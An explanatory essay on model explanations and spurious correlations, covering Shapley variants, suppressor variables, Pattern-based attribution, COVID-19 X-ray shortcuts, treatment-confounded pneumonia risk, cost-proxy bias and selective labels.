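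Chen and colleagues found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with features the model did use. They suggest that observational values could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive trait that its developers removed, although a simple check of correlations could find that too.

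"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, the researchers trained a linear model on loan data to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This is expected because a feature's interventional Shapley value in a linear model is β(x − μ), where β is its coefficient, x its value and μ its average, and that is exactly how much the score falls when the feature moves to its average. The experiment measured only the model's prediction. An applicant who changed those features would not necessarily become more likely to repay.

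Another experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and an invented drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse, so it tended to choose one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to correlated genes the model ignored. This is useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes to study next, not how the model works. Training a less sparse model and using interventional values also recovered more of the genes, and took seconds instead of hours.

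Someone checking whether an X-ray model relies on hospital tags should ask for interventional values, because her question is about the model. She can't tell from the name SHAP whether the values she has are interventional or observational. According to Chen and colleagues, the original paper defined SHAP with observational values but in practice used interventional ones as an approximation.

### A feature can matter to the model without being evidence

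Interventional values give no credit to features that the model doesn't use. But a model can rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the label. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps by removing noise from another feature.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with two features:

X1 = Z + noise

X2 = noise

The label Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. We can think of X1 as the whiteness of a patient's lungs in an X-ray and X2 as the whiteness of an empty corner of the same image. Illness makes the lungs whiter but doesn't affect the corner. A change in exposure affects both, so the noise in X1 is correlated with the noise in X2.

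Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear weights for this problem. In one of their cases, the noise has a variance of 0.8 in X1 and 0.5 in X2, and the correlation is 0.8. The best estimate of the noise in X1 is then

0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5 × X2 ≈ 1.01 × X2

The best model subtracts this estimate from X1. After scaling so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for X2. The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. For normally distributed noise, this gives the following accuracies:

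| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X1 alone | 87% |
| X2 alone | 50%, the same as guessing |
| X1 and X2 | 97% |
| X1 and X2, with X2 then set to its average | 87% |
| X1 and X2, with X2 then shuffled among patients | 81% |

An attribution that gives X2 a large score passes the removal test, because removing X2 lowers the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Shuffling X2 lowers accuracy even more, because the model then subtracts another patient's noise. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME and both kinds of Shapley value generally assign importance to X2. Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem, because the nearest input with the opposite output changes X1 and X2 by almost the same amount, and changing the brightness of a corner would not cure a patient.

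This model uses an empty corner of the image to correct for exposure, which makes it more accurate. A doctor who saw that corner highlighted in a heatmap might reasonably conclude that the model had learned a hospital tag or something equally useless, and reject it. A model that did treat a tag in the corner as evidence of illness could produce an identical heatmap, and both heatmaps could be faithful.

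The same thing can happen with ordinary medical data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a measurement, such as a blood marker, whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model would use the patient's sex to adjust the measurement. A clinician who saw that sex influenced the output could wrongly conclude that one sex was more prone to the disease.

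Haufe and colleagues treat the attribution to X2 as a mistake, because people who use attributions to check models or look for scientific discoveries usually assume that an important feature is related to the label. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their second example, X1 = Y − X2, where Y is the label and X2 is independent of it. The best model adds X1 and X2, so its output is exactly Y. If X2 rises in the real world, X1 falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. But a removal test changes X2 while holding X1 fixed, so the output changes.

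I̶t seems better to say that the attribution is faithful and that the reader has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs should be told about X2, since the model is much less accurate without it. She should also know that the correction may fail elsewhere. At a hospital where the noise in the corner was unrelated to the noise in the lungs, accuracy would fall to 81%, which is worse than using X1 alone. She cannot infer from the attribution that a bright corner is a sign of illness.

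### Methods that require an association with the label

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to meet a condition that rules out suppressors. A method has the statistical association property if it gives a feature non-zero importance only when that feature has a statistical association with the label:

X2 gets importance ⇒ X2 and the label are not independent

The ordinary methods break this rule in the exposure example. A method called Pattern obeys it, by replacing each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For X2 it is

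0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0

where 0.506 is the covariance between X1 and X2, and 0.5 is the variance of X2. The model has subtracted exactly enough of X2 to leave an output that no longer varies with it. The covariance for X1 is about 0.9, so Pattern gives all the credit to the lungs.

Pattern can give credit to a feature with a weight of zero if the feature correlates with the output, just as observational Shapley values gave credit to body mass index. That attribution would fail a removal test for faithfulness. Pattern is therefore useful for finding which features correlate with the model's output, but not for finding what the model computes. It also works only for linear models, and it gives one number per feature for the whole model instead of explaining a particular patient's output.

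PatternGAM extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Even a suppressor can have a steep curve in these models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that people often consider such models easy to interpret because they can look at the curves. PatternGAM measures how each curve varies with the model's total score and then rescales the curve. In hospital data on deaths, Clark and colleagues found a suppressor that carried no information about mortality, and another feature that carried some but which the model used in the opposite direction.

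For other non-linear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal. This method starts with a simple linear approximation of the model near one input, such as a LIME fit, then uses training examples near that input to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output. Using the true label instead of that output would explain the task rather than the model.

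In the first example, the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. X1 and X2 each contain one signal mixed with noise, and X3 contains only the noise. LIME, SHAP and a method based on the model's gradient all gave substantial importance to X3, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The example also exposes a gap in the statistical association property. Neither X1 nor X2 is associated with the label on its own, because the label depends on their combination. Read strictly, the property would rule out assigning importance to any of the three features, even though X1 and X2 together determine the label.

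Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images where they knew which pixels belonged to the shape that determined the label. It generally did better than other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did about as well or better. These filters don't use the model, so a good result on this benchmark is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear.

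PatternLocal is also hard to use in a clinic. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method on images with known answers, which nobody has for a real diagnostic model. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the patient's image, and a doctor who receives an explanation seldom has access to those. The images must also line up, so that the same position shows the same part of the body. Making the neighbourhood very small removes the correlations that PatternLocal needs to detect a suppressor.

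Even a perfect version of these methods would highlight the hospital tag, because the tag is associated with illness in the training images. Its covariance with the tag model's score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Haufe and colleagues accept that the statistical association property is necessary but not sufficient. A feature can have this property because it is a symptom of the disease or because sicker patients went to a particular hospital, and telling these apart requires knowing how the data arose.

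## Decide whether the reported feature is spurious

An engineer who has confirmed that the X-ray model relies on the hospital tag still has to find out why tagged patients were ill more often. She cannot learn this by studying the model, because very different causes of that pattern can produce the same model.

### The same model in two worlds

In two hypothetical worlds, developers end up with the tag model. In both, the tag agrees with illness in 90% of the training images, meaning that either the patient is ill and the image has a tag, or the patient is not ill and the image has none.

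In the ward world, the tag marks X-rays from a ward for the sickest patients. The hospital that buys the model has a similar ward and tags its images the same way, so the tag agrees with illness for 90% of its patients too.

In the archive world, the tag marks where the developers got the image. They took most of their images of ill patients from an archive that stamps a tag on every image, and most of their other images from one that doesn't. The hospital that buys the model tags half its images for reasons unrelated to illness, so whether an image has a tag matches whether the patient is ill only 50% of the time.

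The model's output always follows the tag, so it is right exactly when the tag agrees with illness.

| | Ward world | Archive world |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in training | 90% | 90% |
| Model | 2T + L − 1.5 | 2T + L − 1.5 |
| Explanation for the tagged patient | tag +1.0, opacity −0.3 | tag +1.0, opacity −0.3 |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 90% | 50% |

The same thing would happen with any method that computes an explanation from the model. If the model is the same in both worlds, the method has the same input and produces the same explanation. Information theory has a general version of this argument, the data processing inequality:

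I(world; explanation) ≤ I(world; model)

I(A; B) measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. An explanation computed from the model can therefore carry no more information about the world than the model does. Some methods also use the training data, as SHAP does to compute averages, and their explanations can carry no more information than the model and the data together. The training data don't help here, because they are the same in both worlds too. If the engineer thought the ward was twice as likely as the archive before she read the explanation, she should still think so afterwards.

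The explanation is also useful because it may alert her to a tag she had never noticed. She can now phone the hospital to ask who stamps it, since the explanation doesn't include that information.

Even a few X-rays from the new hospital would be enough for her to decide which world she is probably in. If she runs the model on 20 of them and checks the outputs against the patients' diagnoses, she should expect about 18 to be correct in the ward world and 10 in the archive world. If she decides that she is in the ward world when at least 15 are correct, she would be wrong about 2% of the time in the archive world and 1% of the time in the ward world.

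Real wards and archives would rarely produce identical training data, so a real model might contain some trace of where its images came from, but the engineer would still need outside knowledge to recognise it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes a related point using artificial data with a known true formula. The trained models often deviated from that formula, and an exact explanation of such a model describes the deviation too.

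*An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* describes a real feature that resembles the ward tag. British hospitals could take portable X-ray machines to dedicated COVID-19 wards and disinfect them more easily, so the researchers expected portable X-rays to be more common among the positive cases. A model that recognised images from portable machines could do well in hospitals that worked this way and badly elsewhere.

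### COVID-19 networks that learned where images came from

DeGrave and colleagues trained their networks under conditions closer to the archive world. They modeled their first dataset on those used to build many published COVID-19 detectors. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, while its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection that other researchers had compiled from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between positive and negative images. The second dataset seemed less prone to this problem because all its images came from the same region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals nearby.

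The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. DeGrave and colleagues report scores of 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. They say that networks trained on the first dataset lost half their performance, which presumably means half their advantage over guesswork, since a fall from 0.992 to 0.76 covers about half the distance to 0.5. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other dataset, so collecting images from one region had not solved the problem.

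DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. One was that complex networks might be especially prone to learning confounders, but simpler models had the same problem. The meaning of "positive" also differed between the datasets. Images in scientific publications probably show signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

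To find out which features the networks relied on, they made heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. The attribution for pixel i is

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i)

Here x is the image, x′ is a reference image, and the method measures the slope at random points between them. In a linear model the slope is the weight, so the formula reduces to the rule that gave the tag +1.0, with the average of the reference images as μ. Besides the lungs and the laterality markers, the maps highlighted arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

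The network that redrew negative images as positive ones, and vice versa, changed the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the image borders. It had learned how the two groups of images differed, but the COVID-19 networks did not necessarily rely on those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the redrawn images through the COVID-19 networks, which reliably gave the opposite output. Most of what those networks relied on must therefore have been among the changes.

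The researchers also edited images by hand. Besides swapping laterality markers, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. They reported the results as log odds, which convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
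| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | about 1 in 120 |

For comparison, none of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. But the network still classified the positive image as positive without its original marker, so it must have relied on other features too.

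Some of those features may have worked in both datasets despite being spurious. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks scored about 0.95 or higher even on the dataset they had not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a network trained to detect it could use sex to raise its score in both.

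However, a feature that a network can recognise everywhere is a reliable shortcut only if its correlation with the disease also holds everywhere. The correlation with beam direction differed between the two datasets. In the first, the beam entered from the front in 26% of the images from the public collection and 40% of the negative images. In the Spanish dataset, it did so in 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones. Using the first pattern to classify the Spanish images would therefore produce errors.

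Patient positioning was a better candidate, because DeGrave and colleagues found that it differed similarly between positive and negative images in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure how much positioning contributed, but half the performance had already disappeared at new hospitals, so any contribution from positioning would leave less than half for real signs.

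### Why reliability and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin argue that some of this problem would remain even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation. They describe a chain:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

The model approximates a phenomenon, such as a disease and its visible signs, and the explanation approximates the model. People can check both links. A faithful explanation describes what the model computes, and checking the model's outputs against real outcomes can give people some reason to believe those outputs. Scientists often also want a justified claim about how the phenomenon works, for example that a highlighted feature is part of the disease. Oh and Jin conclude that the two checks cannot justify such a claim, however well the model and the explanation do on them, because neither check uses any information about how the phenomenon works.

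They support this with three cases. In the easiest case, a confounder stops being predictive outside the training data. The laterality markers are an example, and testing the networks at new hospitals exposed the problem.

A confounder is harder to detect when it remains predictive in all the data people can collect. Oh and Jin suggest patient positioning as an example, excluding whatever follows from the direction of the beam. Suppose one model relies on signs of disease and another on positioning, and every available patient has both features or neither. The models then produce the same outputs and get the same test scores. Testing them at another hospital would help only if some patients there had one feature without the other.

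A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the models. Since no such patient turns up by chance, researchers would have to edit an image to create such a case, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. They would need to know something about the disease or the ward to do either.

Faithful explanations are valuable here because test scores cannot distinguish the two models. The explanations would show that one model relies on positioning and the other on signs in the lungs, so a radiologist would know which to reject. She would be using her own knowledge of disease, as Oh and Jin's argument requires, but she could not apply it without knowing which features each model used.

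In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input and relies on no spurious feature. It can still work differently. Suppose the severity of a disease equals the opacity of the worse lung, and two models calculate it from the opacity of the left lung, a, and the right lung, b:

model 1: max(a, b)

model 2: (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

These formulas always give the same answer. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, both give 0.8. But a faithful step-by-step account of model 2 would include the difference between the lungs, which has no role in the disease. A scientist who read model 1's explanation as an account of the disease would be right only by luck, because a colleague who did the same with model 2 would be wrong, despite having equally good test results and an equally faithful explanation.

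This case matters to a researcher who hopes to learn about a disease from a model, but much less to a doctor, because either formula would give her the correct severity for every patient. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable record can justify believing a model's predictions. The doctor's problem is the confounders in the first two cases, because a good record from one set of patients may not apply to hers.

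One reply to Oh and Jin is that developers could build causal knowledge into the model. They might restrict it to the lungs because they know that pneumonia affects the lungs and that a tag is not a symptom. A faithful explanation would then have to name something in the lungs. Oh and Jin agree that this can work, but note that the developers supplied the knowledge when they chose the restriction. If the developers had been wrong about where the disease appears, the explanation would have been just as faithful. The restriction also limits only which region the model uses, so the model could still use either of the two severity formulas.

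Such a model could still rely on a confounder. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, point out that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray vary with a hospital's equipment and settings. Both affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so a heatmap confined to the lungs would not rule them out. Restricting the model is good practical advice, but the developers have to justify the restriction with evidence from outside the model and test whether it has worked.

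### What counts as spurious

The archive tag is spurious by any common definition, but the ward tag is harder to classify. Bell and Wang sorted the 287 papers in their survey by the reason each gave for objecting to a correlation, and some papers gave more than one. The table applies those reasons to the ward tag.

| Reason to call a correlation spurious | Papers | Is the ward tag spurious? |
|---|---|---|
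| It is not causal | 12 | Arguably not, because severe illness puts patients on the ward |
| It does not hold in new data | 126 | Not at a hospital with the same kind of ward |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | Yes for reading lungs, no for deciding whom to see first |
| A person doing the task would not use it | 53 | Yes for a radiologist, perhaps not for a nurse who sorts patients by urgency |
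| Using it is harmful | 80 | It depends on what doctors do with the output |

The causal definition is hard to adapt to medicine. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) divides features into causal ones, which directly drive the outcome, and spurious ones, which predict it only because of shared confounding. A symptom fits neither group because the outcome causes it, as when pneumonia makes the lungs look white on an X-ray. We could also count a feature as causal when the outcome causes it. That would include symptoms, but also the ward tag, because doctors move severely ill patients to the ward, where staff tag their X-rays.

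*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which is about measuring the quality of written work, instead calls a feature spurious if the path connecting it to the label goes through the item's context, or how people captured or selected the item, and not through its quality. For the X-rays, the path from illness to opacity goes through the lungs, while the path to the tag goes through a decision about where to put the patient. This describes the difference well, but someone still has to decide that the second path doesn't count.

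The most common objection is that a correlation does not hold in new data, but whether it holds depends on which data are used. The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. The archive tag predicts the label very well in training, so the definition must refer to some other set of patients. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable population, and that researchers rarely say which populations they have in mind. The choice affects results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one standard test of spurious correlations could do poorly on another. They advise choosing the test that most resembles the problem at hand.

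*From Training to Deployment* uses data from at least three settings and measures how much a model's sensitivity to each feature varies between them. Features that look equally important in one setting may differ in how much that sensitivity varies. But a stable correlation is not necessarily causal. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) warns that a hidden confounder can produce the same correlation in every observed setting, as positioning did in Oh and Jin's second case.

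Which features are relevant depends on the task people have set. Bell and Wang show a photograph of an angler posing with his catch, from a large collection of labeled images. The photograph is labeled "tench", the species of fish, and the collection has no label for "angler" or "person", so only the fish is relevant, although the man is an important part of the picture. Comparing the model with a person has a different drawback, since people often want a model to notice things they would miss. By that standard, the thin collarbone from the earlier example would count as spurious just because no radiologist uses it, even if it were a real sign of risk.

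A correlation can also be real, stable and harmful. Many minority groups receive disproportionate online abuse, so a comment that mentions one of them is more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang note that a moderation system relying on this correlation will penalise innocent comments about those groups.

The ward tag could also do harm if doctors don't know that the model relies on it. In a 2021 statement from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave gives the example of a system that infers that COVID-19 is more likely because it recognises that a patient is elderly. He says that this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that doctors do not expect it and cannot see it, which could lead to an inappropriate diagnosis.

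Suppose a doctor in the ward world knows that her patient is on the ward for the sickest patients, and that half of all patients are ill. The tag appears on 90% of X-rays of ill patients and 10% of the others, so the ward alone raises the odds of illness from 1:1 to 9:1, a 90% probability. If she treats the model's output "ill" as separate evidence of the same strength, she will multiply the odds by nine again and get 81:1, or about 99%. But the output adds nothing to what she already knew from the ward, so the correct probability is still 90%.

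Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) simulated this mistake in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They combined an image model's output with facts about the patient and the hospital as if the two were independent, and scored 0.90. A model trained on everything together scored 0.91, a small but statistically significant difference. They add that hidden reliance on such facts matters less if the model is used alone, because nobody then combines its output with the same facts.

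Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". That is true of which correlations should count, but not of whether a correlation holds. Once a hospital has decided how it will use the model and on which patients, whether the tag agrees with illness 90% or 50% of the time is a matter of fact.

### Evidence that can settle a case

An intervention test, such as swapping the markers, shows whether the model relies on a feature, but not whether the feature is spurious. If an engineer stamped tags at random on the new hospital's X-rays, many of the tag model's outputs would change, and its accuracy would be 50% whichever world she was in. Editing the lungs would also change a good model's output, because a good model relies on them.

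An easier check uses examples in which the feature and the label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in models that classify text, selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. It then tests whether the model predicts the associated label more often on these texts than when the cue is absent. In the hospital group's 100 X-rays, five patients had a tag but were not ill, and the tag model outputs "ill" for all five and for none of the 50 untagged patients. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the tag, but a model that relied on a real symptom would also tend to fail on healthy patients who happened to have that symptom. *UNMASK* uses the check only to decide which cues to investigate with edited texts.

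Researchers can measure how much a model's performance depends on a correlation by testing the model on data from which they have removed that correlation. Badgeley and colleagues did this for a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays. They paired X-rays that showed fractures with fracture-free X-rays that were similar in other ways, so that those other features no longer predicted a fracture.

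| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables, including the scanner and the priority of the order | 0.52 |

After the fullest matching, the network did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been detecting fractures indirectly, through variables associated with them. They repeated the test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match in that case, so the result is evidence only that the model did not rely on those variables.

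Zech and colleagues changed the correlation in the training data instead. Their networks could identify which of two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers assembled several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two institutions. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently at a third institution. When one rate was about ten times the other, the network scored higher on new images from the first two institutions but not on images from the third. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions, so that division must have produced the misleading improvement.

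Researchers can also look for a suspected shortcut before they train a diagnostic model. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 46,894 X-rays of patients with no recorded disease into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about sharpness. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way, then tested both on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness network scored 0.84 at separating positive from negative images and the contrast network scored 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. In three other collections, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guesswork.

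A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored a perfect 1.00 on new images from that collection and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three collections. Another model was trained on images from a single health system, which had collected its positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same period. It scored 0.78 on that system's images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other collections. A buyer who compared only the scores on each developer's own images would have chosen the first model, which did worse on images from elsewhere.

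All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched patients only by age and sex, they would have found almost no change and might have concluded that the network was detecting fractures. They included the scanner and the priority of the order because earlier image-recognition studies had mentioned them. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise researchers to work with clinicians to identify the confounders a model might rely on.

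Interpreting the results also requires domain knowledge. The drop from 0.77 to 0.52 shows that the network depended on the matched variables, but not that all of them were spurious. Low body weight is a real risk factor for hip fracture, and a recent fall is a good reason to suspect one. A doctor who knows what causes hip fractures can tell that these variables are medically relevant and that the scanner's model is not.

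## Trace the feature to how the historical records were made

The hospital tag was misleading because developers combined images from different places. Records from a single place can also mislead, because they depend on how people there treated patients, what they measured, whom they tracked and how they made decisions.

### Past treatment changed the outcome

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's datasets, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

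The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how this method learned the asthma rule mentioned earlier, that asthmatic patients had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying below that of the average pneumonia patient. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get to a doctor sooner.

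The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

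Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, called a GA2M, on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It has the form

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve for one feature, and each g is a map for a pair of features, so people can look at all of them. The GA2M scored 0.857, slightly better than every other method in the comparison, including logistic regression at 0.843.

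The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also revealed two patterns that the researchers had not recognised in the 1990s: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. They warn that although their models "accurately explain the predictions they make", the predictions still rest on correlations.

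In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured these patterns in pneumonia records from 1989. After they adjusted for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. They distinguish a patient's underlying risk from the effective risk, which includes the benefit of treatment. A model trained to predict death from these records learns the effective risk, so a faithful explanation of its output describes that risk.

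The difference matters when someone uses the model to choose the treatment. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients in the records died, and that every asthmatic got intensive care. Of the asthmatics, 5% died, but 20% would have died if doctors had sent them home. A model that predicts each group's death rate gives an asthmatic patient a risk of 5%, and an exact explanation of that prediction is "asthma, −5 percentage points".

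An insurer who expects 1,000 asthmatic customers to catch pneumonia next year can use this model to forecast 50 deaths. If hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way, the forecast will be about right, whereas a model that ignored asthma would predict 100. The explanation is just as faithful for a doctor, but a doctor who sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send home all 1,000, and 200 of them would die.

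The doctor could not have found the 20% in the records, because the hospitals sent no asthmatics home. If the true figure were 2%, the records, the model and the explanation would all be the same. Even if the hospitals had sent home one in ten asthmatics, the death rate among asthmatics would have been 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, still below average. Asthma would have looked protective unless they had sent home at least a third.

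In this example, the hospital would at least notice that its model had predicted a 5% death rate and the actual rate was 20%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the harm makes the model look better. A hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

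Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without. Once the hospital follows the model, the survival gap grows from 20 to 40 percentage points, so tumour growth separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. "Fast growth lowered the predicted survival" is a faithful explanation both before and after the change, but a reader could not tell from it that the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who need it.

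For the simple setting they study, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it cannot have changed anyone's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatment.

### The label stands in for what matters

Developers often can't get a record of what they care about, so they train on something easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. This was reasonable, since sicker patients usually cost more. The inputs came from insurance claims and excluded race.

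The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Number of chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health care system and doctors' attitudes toward Black patients.

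The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. These replacements raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one lives far from a clinic and so spent $1,801 less last year. A faithful explanation of her score might be that her low spending reduced it, and low spending probably does predict low spending next year. But a reader could not tell from this explanation that she is as ill as the other patient. The explanation would also leave out race, since race is not an input.

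Testing the algorithm at another hospital would not expose this fault if the engineer used cost as the label there too. She would have to compare the scores with a measure closer to health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. They also trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospitalisations, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

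The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to train the model on a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### The records leave some people out

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it gives her one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it also arises with bail, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

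These gaps can reverse the apparent relationship between a feature and the outcome. Suppose 10% of a bank's high-income borrowers default. The bank also has 1,000 low-income applicants, and lends only to the 100 whom a loan officer knows to be reliable. Five of them default. Thirty percent of the other 900 would have defaulted, but the bank has no record of that, or of what the loan officer knew. A model trained on the bank's loans learns that low income halves the risk, and a faithful explanation of the model will show this. If the bank then lends to all 1,000 applicants, 275 will default.

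*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a model trained only on accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the correct model. In its example, everyone the model accepts has a good outcome. Because the data contain no failures, training raises the model's weight to the highest value allowed.

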